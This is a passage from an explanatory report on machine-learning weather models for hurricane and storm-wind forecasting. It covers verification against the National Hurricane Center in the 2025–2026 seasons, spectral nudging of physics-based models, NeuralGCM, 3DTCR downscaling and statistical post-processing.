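For 2023–2024, the developers compared how far ahead different models could forecast before reaching a given average error:

| Quantity | Error threshold | Compared with | Gain in lead time |
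|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 300 km | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 27 hours |
| Maximum wind | 7.7 m/s | HWRF, an older US hurricane model | 40 hours |

HWRF had gained about 31 hours over the previous decade. The intensity comparison somewhat favours WeatherNext Cyclones because it sets an ensemble average against a single forecast. The developers acknowledge this but point out that forecasters use ensemble averages in the same way. HAFS, a newer hurricane model, was less accurate on average but predicted intensity better in a fair number of places.

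The success of a model with a grid spacing as coarse as 28 km surprised many researchers, and even a small version with a spacing of 111 km mostly beat earlier models. Google DeepMind calls the reason an open question. Part of the reason may be that the network can estimate a storm's recorded wind from the surrounding weather without resolving the storm's core. ECMWF's AIFS-TC, which corrects the weak storms in AIFS Single, supports this idea. Maier-Gerber and colleagues report that its typical wind error in 2025 was about 5.7 m/s, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's model.

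### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used Google DeepMind's model during the 2025 season. Insurance Institute's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026) summarises the NHC's verification for the Atlantic, and The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* quotes the NHC's results for the eastern Pacific. For 2026, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. The table compares the model with the NHC's official forecasts.

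| Season and region | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | About equal in three Category 5 storms |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | Better from 48 to 120 hours | – |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and eastern and central Pacific | Up to 30% lower error at five days | About equal |

The model's lead is therefore much clearer for track than for intensity. In 2026 the best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a weighted combination of several models that corrects their biases as the season goes on. The model's results can look better for a single storm than for a whole season. For Hurricane Erin in August 2025, Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that Google's model had the best forecasts of both track and intensity for the first three days.

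Matching the official forecasts is still a considerable achievement, given how weak storms were in earlier data-driven models. But the National Weather Service says that NHC forecasters began using data-driven models as guidance during the 2025 season, so the forecasts being compared are not independent. The verification isn't fully independent of the developers either, because Franklin and two NHC verification specialists co-wrote the *Nature* paper. They do, however, score forecasts against public storm records using long-established rules.

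The 2025 results also mix two versions of the model. Until 25 September, its tracker took a weighted average of the storm values around the centre, which smoothed the storm after the network had finished its forecast. Google DeepMind then replaced it with a tracker that reads the values at the centre itself. The network stayed the same, but intensity forecasts improved noticeably and forecasts of the extent of strong winds improved greatly.

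By contrast, Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls AIFS's intensity forecasts for the season a "total flop" despite its good tracks. ECMWF's own experiments, in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, link this difference to training. A model fine-tuned on rollouts, like the operational AIFS, had good tracks but far too little wind. A version fine-tuned without rollouts kept most of the improvement in track and beat the physics-based model on intensity beyond 36 hours. This agrees with the earlier evidence that multi-step training on squared error weakens storms.

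The Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026, Isaias, formed in October, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Franklin's figures end before then, so his Atlantic intensity results include no hurricanes. The eastern Pacific had ten hurricanes, including three that reached Category 5, so almost all the 2026 evidence on strong storms comes from there.

Isaias reached 54 m/s before it struck Florida on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports another clear success for Google's model. Lowry also cites analyses by HurriLab, a weather technology company, that divide hurricane models into three groups, and he stresses the differences among the data-driven ones. A single hurricane can't establish a general ranking, but Google's model and AIFS also differed in 2025. Knowing only that a model is data-driven is therefore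 not enough to predict how well it forecasts hurricane winds.

Low average errors don't guarantee steady forecasts. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the lowest track error, but its predicted track jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast shifted gradually eastward. NHC accepts somewhat less accurate forecasts to keep them consistent, because officials have to base evacuations on them.

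### What the hurricane seasons leave untested

Real-time forecasts have an advantage over tests on past storms because nobody can adjust the model to fit the outcome. They also include practical problems such as late data. But they provide strong evidence only about events that occur and that someone verifies, so far mostly tropical cyclones near the Americas.

There is little comparable evidence for winter storms. The separate wind output of WeatherNext Cyclones covers only tropical cyclones, and midlatitude storms have no equivalent worldwide archive of reviewed peak winds for training a network. For storm Amy, Karmouche and colleagues found that the 42-hour forecasts from AIFS Single and the AIFS-ENS control member were both smoother and weaker than the physics-based forecast. This result comes from one ensemble member in one storm, and a coarser grid partly affected it, but it suggests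 that CRPS training doesn't guarantee full-strength winds outside the tropics.

Forecasts of record-breaking winds are even harder to verify. The studies of records described earlier tested single-forecast models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, not the ensemble models GenCast, FGN and AIFS-ENS. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still outperform AI for extreme weather forecasts*, Zhang says that many data-driven models were built for "general weather conditions". An ensemble might give a small but useful probability to a record wind that a single forecast misses, but checking such probabilities takes many cases. If the true chance of a record is 1% in each case, there is still a 5% chance of seeing no record in 300 independent cases, and two hurricane seasons provide far fewer independent storms.

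## Combining data-driven forecasts with physics or added detail

A physics-based model computes wind from the equations of motion, so it can forecast strong winds without an archive of past peaks. But data-driven models are often better at predicting where storms will be several days ahead. Several weather centres therefore run both and use the data-driven forecast to steer the physics-based model. Other developers have built physical equations into a data-driven model, or added detail or probabilities to a finished forecast.

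### Steering only the large scales

Spectral nudging pulls a physics-based forecast towards a data-driven one while it is running, but only at large scales. Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*, used GraphCast to guide GEM, Canada's global physics-based model. GEM has a grid spacing of about 15 km and takes steps of 7.5 minutes. The method works as follows:

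1. GraphCast makes a forecast from the same analysis as GEM. The program interpolates between GraphCast's six-hour steps to get a value for each GEM step.
2. GEM computes the motion of the air for one step.
3. The program subtracts GEM's wind and temperature from GraphCast's and splits the difference into waves. It keeps waves longer than 2,750 km, removes those shorter than 2,250 km, and keeps part of those in between.
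4. It adds about 1% of the remaining difference to GEM's state.
5. GEM computes the effects of clouds, radiation and friction from the adjusted state, then begins the next step.

If F is the GEM value and G the GraphCast value, the adjustment is

$$F_{\text{new}}=F+\beta\,\frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,[G-F]_{\text{large}}$$

Here Δt is the time step and the relaxation time τ is 12 hours. The factor β is 1 in the middle of the lower atmosphere and falls to 0 below about 1.5 km and above about 10 km.

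Suppose a wave 6,000 km long has an amplitude of 10 m/s in GEM and 12 m/s in GraphCast. One step raises GEM's amplitude to 10.02 m/s. If nothing else changed, the gap would shrink from 2 to 0.7 m/s in 12 hours. A wave 400 km long keeps its full strength in GEM, even if GraphCast has almost smoothed it away. GEM's equations therefore still produce the storm's narrow bands of wind, while the broad flow that carries the storm comes partly from GraphCast.

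Husain and colleagues chose the cutoff by measuring the scale at which GraphCast starts to smooth its forecasts. The forecasts' amplitude was 10% too low at scales of about 1,000 km after one day and 2,500–2,700 km by days 3 to 5. Subich and colleagues had used a similar threshold and found a five-day limit of 1,250 km. The figures probably differ mainly because Husain and colleagues first subtracted the seasonal average, which contains fixed patterns around mountains and coasts that GraphCast reproduces well. For the moving weather alone, GraphCast smooths features much larger than 1,250 km.

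Developers of typhoon forecasts must also choose which scales to nudge. *Improving Typhoon Predictions by Integrating Data-Driven Machine Learning Models with Physics Models* (2024), which nudges a regional model towards Pangu-Weather, explains that nudging all scales can weaken typhoons, while a cutoff at too long a wavelength loses the flow that steers them. *Machine Learning (ML)-Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models* (2025) describes a system that nudges waves longer than 1,000 km towards FuXi, with a relaxation time of six hours. Husain and colleagues found that nudging humidity as well worsened the intensity of tropical cyclones, so they left it free.

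### Better tracks, unchanged intensity

Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced on 27 May that the Canadian system had become the first of its kind in routine use. The operational version uses GEML, the agency's own model built on GraphCast's code. In China, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) nudged the national weather service's global model, CMA-GFS, towards FuXi in *An Online Spectral Nudging-Based Correction System*. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes ECMWF's tests of the method with a special version of AIFS Single. The table compares each hybrid with the same physics-based model run without nudging.

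| Physics-based model | Guide | Gain in lead time | Cyclone tracks | Cyclone intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM (Canada) | GraphCast | Up to 34 hours | More accurate | No significant change |
| CMA-GFS (China) | FuXi | Substantial, no figure in the abstract | Benefit from FuXi's skill | Keeps CMA-GFS's strength |
| ECMWF's model | AIFS Single | 12–18 hours outside the tropics, up to 36 hours within them | Error up to 50 km lower | About the same |

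The ECMWF test is the most thorough, with over 640 ten-day forecasts between June 2024 and February 2026. At day 10, the hybrid's power spectrum closely matched that of the free-running physics-based model, so its lower errors didn't come from smoothing. Severe failures of the large-scale forecast at day 6 fell from 32 to 17 over Europe, North America and East Asia combined.

The results for surface wind are more modest. Against weather stations in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the hybrid's error in 10-metre wind grew more slowly, gaining 6 to 12 hours of lead time. It beat the operational AIFS Single up to day 5. For winds of at least 8 m/s, the top 1% at the stations, the improvement over the free-running model was small and mostly limited to longer lead times. This threshold is also far below destructive wind speeds. In a forecast of storm Amy nearly five days ahead, AIFS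 Single made the strongest winds over western Scotland too weak, while the hybrid came closest to the analysis. This is only one storm, but the result is consistent with what the method should do.

Nudging keeps the physics-based model's faults as well as its strengths. If that model makes hurricanes 10 m/s too weak, as DeMaria and colleagues found for ECMWF's, their winds will still be too weak on a better track. Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling* that the Canadian hybrid also gains almost nothing in the first three days. This fits an earlier test in which Husain and colleagues removed the small scales from both GraphCast and GEM before scoring them. Much of GraphCast's advantage in the first 72 hours disappeared, so that early advantage had come mainly from smoothing. At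 day 5, most of the advantage remained. ECMWF's hybrid did improve short-range forecasts, partly because its guide model has levels close to the ground.

### Nudging smaller scales

To improve its forecasts for the first few days, GEM would mainly need guidance at smaller scales, where a model trained on squared error is already too smooth. Separovic and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GEML with AMSE, the loss that removes the reward for smoothing. GEML's effective resolution for moving weather improved from about 2,500 to 1,250 km. Its coherence matched the squared-error version's until about day 5, then began to fall behind at large scales. This supports AMSE because the extra strength didn't make positions less accurate during those first days.

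They then nudged GEM towards the sharper model at scales well below 2,000 km, and also nudged humidity and levels closer to the ground. Errors on days 2 to 5 were 5–15% lower than those of the operational physics-based model. The new hybrid also beat the standard hybrid at short range, but was up to 10% worse beyond day 3 in winter and day 6 in summer.

ECMWF's developers reduced smoothing in their guide model by training it on shorter rollouts. With 72-hour rollouts, the length used to train the operational AIFS Single, the model lost too much variation even at scales above 2,000 km, so they settled on 36 hours. This is further evidence that multi-step training on squared error weakens forecasts, here at scales much larger than a storm.

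A single member of a probabilistic model is sharper but less useful for guiding a physics-based model. Separovic and colleagues found that individual FourCastNet 3 members, each representing only one possible future, had lower coherence than GEML at every scale. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) instead uses a whole ensemble, nudging each member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble towards a different member of AIFS-ENS. This preserves the spread between members, and the physics-based members still generate their own small-scale variation.

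### Physical equations inside the network's training

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, a model whose two main components are a dynamical core and a neural network. The dynamical core solves the equations for air motion, heat and moisture on a coarse grid. The neural network estimates the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds and turbulence. It works on one vertical column of air at a time, so only the core can carry a storm from one place to another.

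The developers wrote the core so that the training algorithm can trace an error back through hundreds of time steps. The network therefore learns its corrections while interacting with the equations. In earlier hybrids, developers trained the network separately and then inserted it, which could make the model unstable.

The single-forecast version has a loss with three terms:

- The first is squared error, with a filter that removes more of the small scales as lead time increases. A sharp front in the wrong place on day 3 then costs the model little or nothing.
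- The second compares the power spectra of forecast and truth, so that the model still has a reason to produce small-scale variation after the filter has removed it from the first term.
- The third penalizes errors in the average of each wave pattern over a batch of training examples, which discourages persistent bias.

The interaction between the first two terms is easy to see at a single scale. Take a coherence of 0.6 and a true amplitude of 1, and suppose the spectral term is the squared difference in power, with the same weight as the squared error. For a forecast amplitude A, the loss is

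$$(A^2+1-1.2A)+(A^2-1)^2$$

Squared error alone is lowest at A = 0.6. Adding the spectral term moves the minimum to 0.91, and if the filter removes the squared error completely, the minimum moves to 1. Like any spectrum, the spectral term doesn't depend on where the variation is.

In tests on forecasts for 2020, the power spectrum of the 0.7-degree NeuralGCM stayed roughly constant during the forecast, while GraphCast's got worse. NeuralGCM's winds were also more consistent with the pressure field than GraphCast's. However, NeuralGCM's forecasts were still blurrier than those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and NeuralGCM's grid is too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane.

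The comparison with GraphCast can't show that the equations cause this sharpness. NeuralGCM's dynamical core generates small-scale motion from larger motion at every step, as a physics-based model does without any training loss. But the spectral term in NeuralGCM's loss also rewards small-scale motion, and AMSE sharpened GraphCast without any physical equations. The core, the spectral term or the filter could therefore account for much of the difference. Separating their effects would require training NeuralGCM on plain squared error and GraphCast with NeuralGCM's loss. The core also doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour at small scales, since NeuralGCM's energy there changed less during a forecast than in the physics-based ensemble.

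### Rebuilding a cyclone afterwards

A third approach leaves the global forecast unchanged and adds detail only around the storm. FuXi-Extreme learned its added detail from ERA5, where storm winds are already too weak. To get stronger winds, *3DTCR* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used simulations from WRF, a regional physics-based model. The simulations had a grid spacing of 3 km and covered windows about 1,000 km wide, centred on past cyclones in the western North Pacific. They provided 1,903 examples from 2018 to 2024.

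3DTCR is a generative network that turns noise into a weather field, much as a diffusion model does but along a more direct path. The developers first trained it to convert ERA5 fields into the matching 3-km fields, then trained it further on FuXi forecasts. In the second stage, they centred each forecast and simulation on its own storm, so a misplaced storm didn't cause a double penalty, which would have encouraged blurring. During forecasting, a tracking program finds the cyclone in FuXi's output, and 3DTCR rebuilds the wind, temperature and pressure around it at several heights.

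The developers tested it on 2,242 forecasts from 2024, at lead times from 6 hours to 5 days. The table gives errors in maximum 10-metre wind against storm records. The errors for 3DTCR and HRES are calculated from the percentage improvements that Liu and colleagues report. The last column shows the scatter from case to case, which is the typical error with the average bias removed.

| Source of the wind | Typical error (m/s) | Bias (m/s) | Scatter (m/s) |
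|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi | 21.5 | −17.1 | 13.0 |
| ERA5 | 19.6 | −15.4 | 12.1 |
| HRES | 15.0 | −9.4 | 11.7 |
| 3DTCR | 13.6 | −6.7 | 11.9 |
| 3-km simulations | 11.2 | −4.8 | 10.1 |

3DTCR removed about 60% of FuXi's bias but reduced the scatter by less than a tenth. Adding 17.1 m/s to every FuXi forecast to cancel the bias would have given a typical error of 13.0 m/s, slightly better than 3DTCR's. This comparison favors the simple correction, because forecasters would not know the exact bias in advance. It still suggests that 3DTCR improves peak wind mostly by strengthening storms in general, and only slightly by better distinguishing strong storms from weak ones.

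Most of the error also had little to do with lead time. FuXi's typical error was already 19.0 m/s after six hours and rose to 23.9 m/s by day 5. Coarse grids and weak training data probably caused the six-hour error, and 3-km examples address those problems.

A constant correction can't provide the structure of the storm, such as a calm eye inside a ring of strong wind. 3DTCR produced this structure in typhoons Kong-rey and Yagi, and its power spectra came close to those of the 3-km simulations. However, those simulations are also model output and have their own weak bias. 3DTCR also inherits FuXi's track errors. The rebuilt storm doesn't feed back into the global forecast, so a stronger storm on day 2 can't affect FuXi's forecast for day 3.

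### Turning one forecast into probabilities

Statistical post-processing compares past forecasts with what happened and uses the differences to correct new ones. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, applied the existing system of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology to AIFS Single, without changing its settings. For wind, the main steps are:

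1. Interpolate the forecast to a grid of 2.4 km and subtract the average error of the previous 30 days, separately for each grid point and lead time.
2. For each wind threshold, convert the forecast into a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far it is from the threshold.
3. Smooth these numbers slightly over neighbouring points.
4. Replace each number with a probability, based on how often the wind exceeded the threshold after similar numbers in the previous 30 days.

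For example, suppose the threshold is 15 m/s and the scale runs from 0 at 10 m/s to 1 at 20 m/s. A forecast of 13 m/s becomes 0.3. If the wind exceeded 15 m/s in 20% of recent cases whose forecasts also scaled to 0.3, the system gives a 20% probability of exceeding the threshold.

Trotta and colleagues tested post-processing at 569 Australian weather stations over about 16 weeks in 2024. It improved AIFS about as much as it improved ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and early in the forecast all of them were similarly accurate for wind. A weighted blend that included AIFS had significantly lower squared error and CRPS than a blend of the physics-based forecasts alone. Trotta and colleagues also cite a study by Bülte and colleagues in which post-processed Pangu-Weather forecasts matched or beat ECMWF's raw ensemble for at least the first few days.

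There is little evidence about dangerous winds. Trotta and colleagues checked the reliability of the probabilities only at a 12-hour lead time, and their highest threshold was near the 90th percentile of observed wind. A thirty-day history may also contain no severe storm, so the system has little basis for estimating how often its forecasts miss one. A longer history would help if the forecast model hadn't changed during that period.

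Even perfect probabilities for each location don't produce a coherent wind field, because they don't specify how likely the locations are to be hit together. Suppose a power company has lines in four neighbouring areas, each with a correct 25% chance of a storm. The chance that at least one line is hit is 100% if exactly one area always gets the storm, 68% if the areas are independent, and 25% if all four are hit together. The company would plan differently in each case, even though the four probabilities are the same. Post-processed maps can look detailed because the correction for each grid point reflects local terrain. That detail is often correct, but it comes from the terrain rather than the storm.

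Blending can help when two models err in opposite directions. Pangu-Weather made the jets over the South China Sea too weak and ECMWF's model made them too strong, and Messori and colleagues report that combining the two took advantage of these opposite biases. But if the models put a jet in different places, averaging their forecasts would weaken it, just as averaging ensemble members does.

### Cost, physics and the truth of the detail

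All four methods start from an analysis made partly with a physics-based model, but they differ in how much they need such a model afterwards.

| Method | Computing cost | Physics-based model during the forecast | Evidence about the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral nudging | 13% more than ECMWF's physics-based forecast, plus a cheap data-driven one | Full model | Realistic spectrum, slightly lower errors for strong wind at stations |
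| NeuralGCM | Far below a conventional physics-based model | Coarse solver inside the model | Realistic spectrum and balance, but blurrier than ECMWF's model |
| 3DTCR | About 3 minutes on one graphics processor for five days | None, but 3-km simulations for training | Better peak wind against records, structure checked mainly against simulations |
| Post-processing | No extra weather model | None | Probabilities checked at stations, no storm structure |

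The evidence that added detail is at least partly correct is strongest for nudging. Nudged forecasts have storms as sharp as those in the free-running model but lower errors, so more of the wind must be in the right place. The improvement probably comes from moving whole weather systems, since nudging gives the model no direct information about a front or wind band within them. 3DTCR leaves the storm where FuXi predicted it, so a ring of strong wind may be realistic but lie 200 km from the real one.

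Nudging takes little extra computation only for a centre that already runs a global physics-based model. Other users need much less computation to run 3DTCR than to simulate the storm themselves. WRF takes about 12 hours on 32 processor cores to simulate the same five days in a window that follows the cyclone, and about 400 hours for the whole western North Pacific.
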